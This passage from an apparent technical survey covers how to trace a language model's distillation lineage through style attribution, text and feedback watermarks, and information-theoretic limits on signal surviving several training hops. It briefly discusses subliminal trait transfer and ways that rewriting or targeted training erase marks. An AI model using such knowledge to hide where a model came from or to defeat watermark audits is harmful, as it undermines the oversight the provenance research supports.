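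Rewriting is common in real chains. For example, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning before R1 trained on it. Rawat and colleagues leave open whether their method would attribute such data to the model that wrote the original, the rewriter, both or neither. The fingerprinting results suggest that some of the original model's style can survive a rewrite, but those results come from the rewritten text, not from a student trained on it.

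### A student of a student

None of the five studies includes the crucial experiment for a chain of generators, which would have two hops. R1 would write training data for model B, and B would then write training data for model C, which starts from a fresh base. The experiment would show whether an output test assigns C to B or to R1.

The twelve R1 descendants are no substitute for a chain in which a second model passes on the teacher's style in text. Two of them received new R1 answers after their parents had learned from R1. The other ten did not, and inherited R1's habits through their parents' weights, which later training left largely in place. Those ten show that a teacher's style can survive reinforcement learning when it is inherited through weights.

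Jang and colleagues' data contain two closer cases. The developers of Sky-T1 7B trained it on answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, then applied reinforcement learning, and later fine-tuned it on a mixture of QwQ's answers and its own. The developers of dParallel started from Dream-7B, which had learned from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained it on its own outputs. In both cases, relative to the rest of the pool, the final model was still closer to its original teachers than the base model had been. But both models kept their weights from one stage to the next, and Sky-T1 was trained on QwQ's answers a second time.

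A test with closely related models gives some idea of what might happen to C. Jang and colleagues tested seven public models trained on R1's answers. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT assigned all seven to R1. When the researchers added the other six R1 students as candidates for each model, SCOUT chose R1 for only one of the seven. The other text-only methods also fell to one. DistillDetect, given the correct earlier checkpoint, still chose R1 for six.

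Calibration partly explains the failure, because adding R1's students to the pool lowers the average distance from R1 and makes a suspect's closeness to R1 look less unusual. But the uncalibrated distances failed just as badly, because the suspects' grammar was closer to that of R1's other students than to R1's own. Calibration adjusts a candidate's distances by the same amount for every suspect, so it can't remove a likeness specific to one suspect and one candidate, such as a shared base model.

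These added models were siblings of the suspect and had not taught it, so the result does not answer the two-hop question. But it suggests that the verdict on C would depend heavily on which models are in the pool. C may well look closer to B, its actual teacher, if B is included. Otherwise, SCOUT might identify R1 as the teacher, even though C was never trained on R1's answers. A verdict for R1 is therefore best read as meaning that the teacher was R1 or a model close to it.

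However, classifiers can distinguish students from their teachers. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to tell three students from their own teachers, and these were right 75, 78 and 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For pairs of related Llama models, accuracy was only 61 to 72 percent. The texts of B and R1 therefore contain some information that separates the two models, but it is unknown whether enough of it would reach C.

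QwQ-32B generated the mathematics and programming answers in Olmo 3 Think's training data, and R1 generated the chat and safety answers. When Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to QwQ-32B, using the earlier QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, R1 ranked first among the candidate teachers by a wide margin. R1 was released between the two QwQ models, which is consistent with this result. Rawat and colleagues regard the finding as preliminary, but if R1 did help to train QwQ-32B, its style could have reached Olmo both directly and through QwQ-32B.

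Jang and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to mathematics problems moved closer to R1's after fine-tuning and stayed closer through the later stages. Their pool contained QwQ-32B-Preview but not QwQ-32B itself. The shift could therefore reflect R1's direct influence, its influence through an intermediate model, or a similarity between R1 and QwQ-32B that has some other cause. Adding QwQ-32B to the pool would be an easy first check, though the relatives test suggests the result might be unclear.

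OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS poses a similar problem. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier checkpoint, so they used the much older GPT-2 XL as a rough reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. OpenAI's o1 is also a plausible teacher. It ranked low, but OpenAI hides its full reasoning, which lowers its score. A separate test found that GPT-OSS tends to use unusual Unicode characters, which is typical of o1 and its successor o3. R1 also tested positive, so it may have learned from o1 too. GPT-OSS could therefore have learned directly from o1, and R1 could rank high only because both models resemble o1. The scores cannot distinguish this from a chain in which o1 taught R1 and R1 taught GPT-OSS.

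### When later training hides the source

Jang and colleagues could still detect the teacher's style after reinforcement learning and preference optimization in all the public models they followed. Across thirteen training sequences with five teachers, every checkpoint after distillation was closer to its teacher, relative to the rest of the pool, than the starting model had been. The style didn't fade steadily. Seven of the twelve R1 descendants were further toward R1 than their parents on one mathematics set, and three were on the other.

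Training on another model's answers, however, can change which teacher is identified. Jang and colleagues gave students that had learned from one teacher a second round of supervised fine-tuning on another teacher's answers. By the end of the round, SCOUT assigned all 36 students to the later teacher. Its attribution did not change for any of the 18 comparison students that continued with their original teacher.

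To test whether the earlier teacher was still detectable, the researchers ran 18 more cases with the later teacher removed from the pool. SCOUT ranked the earlier teacher first in six of them, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. The current style of a model that has learned from several teachers in turn may therefore reveal only the latest one, and an abstention does not rule out the earlier ones.

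A better text-only method might recover more, but any such method has a limit. Suppose two training histories are equally likely beforehand, and let TV be the total variation distance between the answers they produce, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of possible answers. Jang and colleagues show that no auditor who sees only the answers can tell the histories apart with average accuracy above (1 + TV) ÷ 2. If TV is 0.2, the limit is 60 percent. If the two histories produce identical answers, the limit is 50 percent, which is no better than chance.

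The ceiling applies to evidence from a model's current answers, so an auditor who reaches it needs other evidence. Saved checkpoints can show the model before it was trained on the later teacher's answers, and measurements of internal activations may reveal a trait that no longer appears in its text. A teacher's owner can also add a watermark, a deliberate statistical mark, in advance to everything the teacher writes.

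## Detecting marks that a generator leaves in its text

A model's owner can watermark its text by using a secret key to steer the random choices the model makes as it writes. Readers can't see the pattern this leaves, but anyone with the key can test for it. A student model trained on the marked text picks up a faint version of the pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. Unlike a style, which related models can share, the pattern depends on one owner's key.

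### How a key marks a text

One common scheme makes the model favor certain "green" tokens. Before the model generates each token, a program uses the key and the last few tokens, called the watermark window, to pick a set of green tokens, perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary, and raises the probability of each one. The set looks random but is always the same for the same key and window. About a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text would be green by chance, and the share is noticeably higher in marked text. The scheme can make the text worse because the model favors some words it would otherwise have passed over.

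Gumbel-max, a method that Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed, leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. For each candidate token v, the key and the window determine a number R(v) between 0 and 1. If the model gives v the probability p(v), it writes the token with the largest value of

R(v)^(1/p(v))

Suppose a teacher has to name an animal (the R values are invented):

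| Token | p | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The teacher writes "cat" because "dog", despite its higher R value, has too low a probability to win. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability implies. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. But an owner who uses only one key gets the same winner every time this window comes up with these probabilities. A student that sees the window repeatedly therefore learns to give "cat" a higher probability than the teacher does.

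To test a text, the detector recomputes R for each of its T tokens and adds up a score:

S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

Here "cat" contributes −ln(0.1), or 2.3. In unmarked text a token contributes 1 on average, and S follows a gamma distribution with shape T and scale 1. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least S. It equals Γ(T, S) ÷ Γ(T), where Γ(T, S) is the upper incomplete gamma function. If ten tokens score 18 in total, the p-value is about 0.015, which is weak evidence. If 100 tokens score 180, the same average per token, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

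The mark is stronger when the text is less predictable. The expected score of a marked text is at least T + 0.645H, where H is the text's entropy, the model's uncertainty summed over all the tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, the model almost always picks it whatever its R value, so that token provides almost no evidence of the mark.

### How the mark reaches a student

This detector usually finds little in a student's ordinary output, because the student has learned only a small part of the bias. The student also can learn the bias only for windows in its training data, since the tokens the key favors after one window are unrelated to those it favors after another.

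Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, devised tests that detect this residue with a reliable p-value, even when only a small part of the student's training text was marked. They fed marked text from the teacher into the student and scored the token the student predicted at each position. This tests the student on windows it has probably seen, but it requires access to the student's internal probabilities. When they could only chat with the student, they prompted it with the teacher's instructions and scored only the parts of its answers whose windows were common in the teacher's text.

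The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark. The researchers mixed these with unwatermarked pairs in different proportions and fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on each mixture. With access to the student's weights, they scored 225,000 tokens and obtained a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. They tested on new text, so the teacher's owner did not need to know which outputs the student had trained on. With only chat access, they needed about 10 percent watermarked text and 600,000 scored tokens, or roughly 10,000 queries, to reach similar confidence. If the owner knew which outputs the student had trained on, 1 percent watermarked text was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ with open weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ through chat.

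The test can falsely detect training on marked text if it counts repeated text. A marked prompt already contains favored tokens, and a student may copy them. When Sander and colleagues left such repeats in, the chat test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had never trained on marked text. Removing the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A watermark that is easy to detect in the teacher's text can still leave a weak trace in the student if its window is long. Gumbel-max's trace in the student had a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷ with one-token windows and about 10⁻³ with four-token windows, although the teacher's own text was almost as easy to detect with the longer windows. Short windows recur more often, so the student has more chances to learn what follows them.

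### Reasoning traces

The TextSeal experiment, from May 2026, tested whether a student model inherits a watermark from its teacher's written-out reasoning, the kind of data that R1's students learned from. TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, so that the same prompt can produce different answers. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned from R1. It solved 5,000 mathematics problems under each of four conditions: Gumbel-max, TextSeal, Google's SynthID-Text watermark and no watermark.

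Sander and colleagues kept traces that were complete, correct and free of long repetitions, and dropped problems the student could already solve. They then fine-tuned the student, Qwen2.5-3B, on the remaining 1,991 to 2,408 traces per condition. All three watermarks transferred to the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when they gave more weight to positions where the next token was uncertain.

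To rule out copying, the researchers scored each window only at its first appearance in a trace, and counted each combination of window and predicted token once across all traces. The filter had kept more traces for some watermarks than for others, so they tested whether the amount of training data explained the result by repeating the experiment with 1,991 traces per condition, and again with about 15.1 million characters per condition. Detection remained strong, but the ranking changed. TextSeal had ranked above Gumbel-max only because more of its traces passed the filter, and with equal data Gumbel-max left the stronger signal per token.

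These p-values come from the best case for an owner, in which the test used the student's weights and the same traces the student had trained on. An owner with neither should expect much weaker evidence, as the 2024 results for chat access show.

### Choosing tokens for their effect on a student

A green-list watermark raises every green token equally, including tokens that a student would hardly ever write. Antidistillation fingerprinting, introduced in February 2026, concentrates on tokens that should change the student most. The owner doesn't know who the student will be, so Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a small proxy model in its place. Let q be the proxy's probability for a token and L its total probability for all green tokens. The method changes the teacher's raw score for the token in proportion to

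q × (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q × L if it is not.

Suppose the proxy gives "owl" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.1, and that "cat" and "dog" are green. Then L is 0.4, and the changes are −0.24 for "owl", +0.18 for "cat" and +0.06 for "dog". An ordinary green list would raise "cat" and "dog" by the same amount. The formula approximates how much training on each token would raise the proxy's probability of writing green tokens.

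On school mathematics problems, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, which is still weak evidence for accusing anyone. Stronger marks give lower p-values but make the teacher's answers less accurate. In one comparison at strong settings, the teacher solved 52 percent of the problems with the new method and 47 percent with a green list. The new method also beat the green list when the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, which is important because an owner will rarely guess correctly which model the student is. When marked answers made up only a small share of the training data, both methods left weak traces and the new method lost its advantage.

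### A mark carried by scores alone

Some teachers pass no text to the student. For example, Qwen3-32B acted as a judge in part of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, so it influenced Olmo through scores. A text watermark can't trace that influence because there is no text to watermark.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for marking the scores that a judge gives a student model. The judge's owner picks several pairs of alternatives, such as ending an answer with "Therefore" or "So", or solving a programming problem from the top down or the bottom up, and registers one of each pair as preferred. The student writes its own answers, and the judge grades them from 0 to 100. If an answer earns at least 60 and uses the registered alternative, the judge adds 5 points. It subtracts 5 if the answer uses the other one. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning,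 the student comes to use the registered alternatives more often.

With one pair at a time, students' correct answers used the registered choice 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points more often than those of students trained on unmarked scores. With four pairs at once, the increase was 7.6 to 15.4 points. To detect the mark, the owner compares a suspect model with 100 reference models of the same family that never received marked scores. All eight marked models scored above every reference model, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

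The p-value for each marked model was 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 references, so the test can't produce p-values as small as those of the text watermarks. Four pairs also give only 16 possible codes, too few to tell many judges apart. The mark remained after ordinary further training, but reinforcement learning aimed at removing it cut the effect in the largest student to 1.8 points.

### What happens at the second hop

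In a longer chain, the student generates the next dataset with ordinary random numbers instead of the teacher's key, so only the bias it has learned can pass to a third model. The bias for a particular window can pass on only if the student saw that window in marked text and then wrote it again often enough for the third model to learn from it. A registered preference from Radioactive Feedback might pass on more easily, because a habit of solving problems from the bottom up does not depend on particular windows. None of these four text studies trained a third model to test either kind of transfer.

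*BitMark for Infinity* (Kerner, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark for images that is meant to persist down a lineage of models, so that an owner can keep its model's output, and images derived from that output, out of its own training data. The paper tests only one hop, in which other image generators were fine-tuned on marked images from a model called Infinity-2B. With the detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked images, it flagged 99.7 percent of the images from a second Infinity-2B and 98.9 percent of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It flagged only about 25 percent of images from VAR models and 4 percent from RAR models, so the mark can nearly vanish in one hop, depending on the student model.

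*GenoTrace* (Yang and Liu, 2026), which presents a watermark for models that generate DNA sequences, comes closest to testing the second hop. Yang and Liu fine-tuned a teacher on marked sequences, then trained a student from it. The student's sequences scored 8.43 standard deviations above chance on average, and 95.3 percent of them passed the detection threshold. With an unmarked teacher, the figures were 0.38 standard deviations and 9.8 percent.

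This is a true second hop only if the middle model generated its sequences with the watermark off; otherwise, the student learned a fresh mark. The high score is a reason for caution, because a plain green-list watermark in the main experiment averaged only 3.99 after one hop, and a residue should weaken with each further hop. But another configuration reached 17.88 after one hop, so the comparison isn't decisive. The threshold was also too lenient. It should have flagged about 1 percent of the control's sequences but flagged nearly ten times as many. The result is at most a hint that a mark can survive two hops in DNA models.

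### How many tokens a weaker mark needs

Although nobody in these studies measured the loss at a second hop in text, we can calculate what a given loss would cost. For green-list marks, Xu and colleagues derive a conservative p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Here n is the number of scored tokens, each after a different window, g is the observed green share, and γ is the share expected without a mark. Solving for n gives

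n = ln(1/p) ÷ [2(g − γ)²]

Suppose γ is 50 percent, the auditor wants a p-value of 10⁻⁵, and each hop keeps a tenth of the bias. The retention is invented, but the token counts follow from the formula:

| Model tested | Green share | Excess over 50% | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked teacher | 70% | 20 points | 144 |
| Student | 52% | 2 points | about 14,400 |
| Student's student | 50.2% | 0.2 points | about 1.44 million |

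A tenfold drop in the bias raises the number of tokens needed a hundredfold. In general, a hop that keeps a share r of the bias multiplies that number by 1/r². Mixing in other data raises it further. If only 5 percent of the third model's training text came from the student, and the bias shrank in proportion, the last figure would grow 400-fold to about 576 million.

A test of 1.44 million tokens is feasible with open weights, since the TextSeal experiment scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million per watermark. Testing hundreds of millions would be much harder. It would take more computing time, and each token must follow a different window, but most windows carry no trace if the third model never learned anything from them. In the 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues found that p-values stopped improving after a certain number of tokens.

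If the test succeeded on a third model, it would identify the key more reliably than a comparison of styles identifies a teacher. It still wouldn't show how the mark reached that model, which could have trained on the student's answers or on some of the teacher's marked text that had ended up in its data.

### What a mark cannot trace

The owner of a teacher model has to set up a watermark before the teacher generates the data. It is too late to watermark the R1 answers in Olmo 3's training set, or any other text that developers have already collected.

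Claude's watermark is a recent example. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It covers quality, cost, editing and privacy but does not mention training other models on marked text. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which lists the models with watermarks, including several older ones, does not mention it either. SynthID-Text passed to a student in the TextSeal experiment, so a student of Claude may well inherit a trace. This depends on Anthropic's settings, such as the length of the window, and a test designed for students would need Anthropic's key. Outsiders can at most apply for access to a detector, currently in private preview, that checks a piece of text.

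A text watermark also identifies the generator, not the prompt or principle behind its answer. The key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens the watermark favors, so the same key marks an answer whether the teacher was following a safety rule or a user's instruction. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the chat. An owner could narrow the search to one dataset by using a different key for each, but would have to plan this in advance.

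Text carries little of the watermark when the generator has few choices of wording. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where only one continuation is right, and notes that code and lightly proofread text carry less of the watermark for the same reason. An investigator might want to trace a teacher model's refusals, for example, but if the teacher refuses with the same stock sentence every time, those refusals carry almost no watermark, however strongly they shape the student.

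Later processing can also weaken the trace. In the 2024 study, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Rewriting the data before training is more damaging because it replaces the teacher's word choices. For instance, when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote part of R1-Zero's reasoning, it would have erased much of any watermark in the original while keeping the steps of the argument. A trait carried by those steps could reach the student intact, so a missing mark is not evidence that the trait came from elsewhere.

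## How much signal theory says each step must lose

The watermark calculation assumed that each hop keeps a tenth of the bias. We can't derive the real figure for a particular chain from theory alone, but information theory sets an upper limit on what any chain can preserve, and models of learning predict where a trait drifts when each learner teaches the next.

### Information about the root cannot grow

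Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two safety rules and puts the chosen one in a teacher's prompt. The teacher writes a dataset and a student trains on it. Call the rule U, the dataset X and the student Y. If the rule can affect the student only through the dataset, the three form a Markov chain, written U → X → Y, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(U; Y) ≤ I(U; X)

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The coin toss creates one bit of uncertainty about the rule. If the dataset contains half a bit of information about the rule, no training method can produce a student that contains more. The same limit applies to further processing steps, such as filtering the data, rewriting it or having the student write a second dataset.

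The inequality also covers information that nobody knows how to extract. In subliminal learning, the teacher's text must contain information about the trait, and training a suitable student is one way to extract it. Failing to find information in a dataset therefore puts no limit on what a student trained on that dataset can learn.

The data-processing inequality allows a hop to lose no information. A loss is guaranteed if the hop's contraction coefficient, the largest share of upstream information that can get through, is below 1. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, characterize the coefficient as the largest possible value of I(U; Y) ÷ I(U; X), where U is the upstream source and the hop goes from X to Y. If two hops have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, at most 30 percent of the information survives both.

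### A yes/no fact that flips one time in ten

Suppose the root input determines many yes/no facts about a model's writing, such as whether it ends its answers with a summary, and each hop flips each fact with probability 0.1. After one hop, the correlation between the original facts and the copies is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Each further hop multiplies it by 0.8, so after five hops it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The contraction coefficient for information is the square of the one-hop correlation, 0.64.

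An auditor who has the root's list of facts can count how many the last model shares. An unrelated model would match about half by chance. The p-value formula that Xu and colleagues derived for green-list watermarks fits this test too, and for a p-value of 10⁻⁵ it gives these numbers:

| Hops | Correlation with the root | Facts that match | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 36 |
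| 2 | 0.64 | 82% | 57 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 215 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | about 2,000 |

The test needs about six times as many facts after five hops as after one, because the four extra hops leave 0.64⁴, or about a sixth, of the signal. This is an approximation for weak signals, and the exact mutual information per fact falls slightly more, from 0.53 bits after one hop to 0.08 after five.

The auditor needs to ask about 215 separate facts. Asking about the same fact repeatedly is no substitute, because if a hop flipped it, the last model will give the flipped answer every time. With only one fact, the best possible auditor would guess the root's version correctly 66 percent of the time after five hops.

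But a training hop rarely depends on a single copy of a fact. Suppose a teacher shows the same habit in eleven answers, noise flips each one with probability 0.1, and the student adopts the majority version. The student then gets the habit wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and after five such hops the correlation is still above 0.99. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the coefficient approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of noisy symbols per hop grows. So a habit present in thousands of answers may be passed on with almost no loss, while one that appears in only two or three is easily lost.

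Dobrushin's coefficient, the version for total variation distance, has a similar problem. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) points out that it often equals 1, in which case it doesn't guarantee any loss. This happens whenever two possible inputs produce outputs that never overlap, and two teachers that write in different languages would probably cause it. To predict what a real hop loses, we need either a measurement or a model of how students learn.

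### Drift toward the base model

The best-known model of this kind comes from research on how human languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each learner learns from the previous learner's utterances. Every learner starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each possible language. It hears some utterances, updates the prior by Bayes' rule to get a posterior, picks a language at random according to the posterior, and produces utterances for the next learner.

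Griffiths and Kalish proved that such a chain converges to the prior. After enough generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke. If one generation's languages already follow the prior, their utterances have exactly the distribution that the next learner would expect before hearing anything. Averaging the posterior over that distribution gives back the prior, so the next generation's languages follow the prior too. The chain converges to the prior as long as it can move between all the languages.

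How fast the chain converges depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of its matrix of transition probabilities. With two languages, this eigenvalue is 1 minus the sum of the two probabilities of switching. If learners switch with probability 0.1 in each direction, it is 0.8, the same as in the chain of yes/no facts.

For language models, the base model and its tendencies are the natural counterpart of the prior. A restart design fits the theory best because every generation begins from the same base model.

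Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, worked out the case in which learners estimate how often to use a word, and it gives a formula for retention. Suppose a base model treats its preference for owls as if it had already seen a answers that named owls and b answers that named something else. Its prior average is m = a/(a + b). The teacher names owls with probability θ, and the student sees n of its answers, x of which name owls. The average of the student's posterior is

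(x + a) ÷ (n + a + b)

On average x equals nθ. Putting that in and subtracting m gives

expected new preference − m = [n ÷ (n + a + b)] × (θ − m)

So each hop multiplies the average deviation from the prior by n/(n + a + b). If a = 1 and b = 9, the base model names owls 10 percent of the time. Suppose the first teacher names them 60 percent of the time. With 90 answers per hop, the factor is 0.9, and the average preference falls to 55 percent after one hop. After ten hops, 35 percent of the deviation remains and the average preference is 27 percent. With 1,000 answers per hop, 91 percent of the deviation remains after ten hops and the average preference is still 55 percent.

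Here n counts only answers that bear on the trait, which can be a small part of a dataset. If developers also add 90 outside answers at every hop, and those answers name owls at the base rate, the factor drops from 0.9 to 90/190, or 0.47. After ten hops, less than a tenth of a percent of the deviation remains.

Single lineages can also end far from the average. In the original case with 90 answers, the model implies a standard deviation of about 14 points around the average of 27 percent after ten hops. Lineages whose first teacher named owls at the base rate average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. A final model that names owls 20 percent of the time could easily come from either group. Asking it more questions would give a more precise estimate of its own rate but wouldn't settle which kind of teacher its lineage started from.

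*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) provides some evidence for this drift. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations on model-written passages, restarting from the same base model each time. They began some lineages with ordinary text and others with artificial, perfectly regular text. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. The scores for the two groups were 0.47 and 0.54 respectively at the third generation, and 0.31 and 0.33 at the tenth. The gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.02, as one would expect if the base model determines where the lineages end up.

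When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70 percent of passages that a larger model scored highest, grammatical consistency held up, but keeping a random 70 percent did not have this effect. By filtering at every step, developers can evidently steer a lineage away from the outcome the base model alone would produce.

The theory assumes ideal Bayesian learners, but Zhu and Griffiths (2024) warn in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* that neural networks are far from this ideal. Real chains such as R1 to Olmo also change base models, so they have no single prior to converge to.

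### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Suppose a learner who has seen the data assigns 51 percent probability to one hypothesis and 49 percent to another. A learner who samples from these probabilities would choose each hypothesis about half the time, whereas one who picks the likeliest would choose the first every time. A slight bias in the prior then decides every close case in every generation.

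Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, calculated how large the exaggeration can be. Their toy languages sort four meanings into four classes, and a language is fully regular if all the meanings share a class. The prior slightly favors regularity, but the four fully regular languages together have a prior probability of only 2.3 percent. Chains of samplers would eventually speak one of them 2.3 percent of the time. For learners who pick the most probable language, the figure was 58 percent when each saw ten examples and rose to 84 percent when each saw only three.

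A trait can also reach an extreme without any prior bias. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) analyzes a learner who sees six heads in ten coin flips, concludes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and generates ten flips at that rate for the next learner. The average over many chains stays at 60 percent heads. But a chain that reaches ten heads or none stays there, so eventually 60 percent of chains show only heads and 40 percent show none. A researcher who averaged over chains would report perfect retention, even though no chain kept the 60 percent preference.

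Cui and Yu then tested which kind of learner language models resemble by prompting them, without any training. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini behaved much like the learner who copies the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached the same distribution from every starting point, as samplers would. When guessing a person's life expectancy, all the models behaved like samplers. The behavior therefore depends on both the task and the model, and we can't assume that fine-tuning follows either kind of learner.

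The way developers generate data also affects what the student learns. A teacher that gives "owl" a probability of 60 percent will write it about 60 percent of the time under ordinary sampling. If the developers always take the most probable token, the teacher will write "owl" every time, and its student will learn a much stronger preference than the teacher had.

### Adding up influence over several paths

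A real lineage is usually a graph with several routes from a source to the final model. The simplest approximation gives each edge a weight, which is how many points a student's trait rises when its teacher's trait rises by one point. In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of its edge weights, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all paths (*Graphical Criteria for Efficient Total Effect Estimation via Adjustment*, 2019).

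Olmo 3 Think learned from both R1 and QwQ-32B. Suppose that R1 also helped train QwQ-32B, as Rawat and colleagues' preliminary result suggests, and that the weights are as follows (all invented):

| Path from R1 to Olmo | Weights | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Through QwQ-32B | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.5 |

If R1's trait rose by 10 points, Olmo's would rise by 5. Removing R1's own answers from Olmo's dataset would remove only 3 of those points, since the other 2 come through QwQ. To isolate the direct path, an investigator would have to hold QwQ fixed. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) calls the effect measured this way a controlled total effect, which excludes every path through the variables held fixed.

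Weights can be negative. For example, preference optimization could push the student away from a trait of the model that wrote the rejected answers. Two strong paths with opposite signs could then cancel out, and the source would seem to have no influence.

When information travels over several paths, Polyanskiy and Wu show that the share that gets through is at most the sum of the path products, with each weight replaced by a contraction coefficient. This limit is often loose. Suppose an auditor can examine two students of the same teacher, each with a coefficient of 0.64. The sum is 1.28, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1, but a tighter version of the bound gives 1 − 0.36², or 87 percent. Examining a suspect model's siblings may therefore recover evidence that the suspect alone has lost.

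The linear approximation is most plausible for small changes, which are also the case covered by a gradient theorem on imitation. It breaks down when a trait nears its maximum, because two teachers that could each raise a habit to 90 percent can't together raise it to 180 percent. It also fails at thresholds. If a filter drops every answer with more than a set amount of Chinese text, a small increase in a teacher's language mixing could cause an answer to be dropped.

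Google DeepMind's experiment on date confusion shows how hard it can be to give an edge a single weight. The deletion test would give the answers that mentioned a date a weight near zero, while the replacement test would attribute the whole effect to them.

### Side paths that break the simple chain

The data processing inequality applies only if the root reaches the student through the dataset alone. In practice there are often other routes. For example, a later base model may train on a web page that contains the first teacher's answers. Developers also often reuse prompts, so if a trait's root input is a set of prompts, those prompts may reach the last model directly even though every intermediate model rewrote the answers.

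A shared base model is the most common side path. If the base already had the trait, every model in the lineage could inherit it from there, and the text might contribute nothing. Even in a restart design, each generation descends from the base.

If a side path bypasses the dataset, the last model can contain more information about the root than the dataset before it. The inequality still holds if X includes everything the student received, including base weights, prompts and answers. If a student shows a trait that its recorded inputs could not have given it, the record must be missing an edge. In practice, subliminal learning makes it difficult to rule out those inputs as the source.

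### When a trait grows and its origin fades

The inequality limits information about the root but not the strength of the trait. Suppose a base model strongly favors some habit, with a = 9 and b = 1, so its prior average is 90 percent. Two lineages start from it with 90 answers per hop. The first teacher shows the habit 60 percent of the time in one lineage and 20 percent in the other. After ten hops, the averages are 80 and 66 percent. The habit has grown in both lineages, but the gap that could reveal the first teacher has shrunk from 40 points to 14.

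Griffiths and Kalish describe an extreme version, in which each learner picks the most likely hypothesis but receives data too noisy to ever outweigh its prior. The learner then adopts the language its prior favors, whatever its teacher spoke. From the second learner on, everyone speaks that language regardless of what the first learner spoke, so the trait is at 100 percent but carries no information about its origin.

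To measure what came from a particular root, an investigator therefore needs a control lineage with the same base model and a different root. The difference between the two lineages is the part due to the root. Without that comparison, a strong trait in the final model may only reflect the base model.

Research on model collapse concerns a different loss, that of variety. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe collapse as a decline in performance over generations trained on model-written data, in which common patterns take over and rare ones disappear. In the limit, a language model trained only on its own output puts all its probability on one outcome, much like the coin chains that end in all heads. Xie and Hu conclude that such closed loops collapse, but that loops can stay stable if the synthetic share of their data stays below a limit that depends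 on the task. Researchers still disagree about that limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows, while *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that mixtures with 10 to 20 percent maintained performance over one to three rounds. These findings are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. Neither shows whether anyone could still trace a trait after variety is lost. If each lineage ends up naming only its first teacher's favorite animal, the animal still identifies the teacher, but if every lineage ends up naming only owls, the evidence of origin is gone.

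## Measuring how a trait fades when the training data shows no sign of it

Researchers have to measure how much of a trait survives a real hop, because theory doesn't give the amount. Subliminal learning is useful for this because the student cannot have copied the trait from visible examples.

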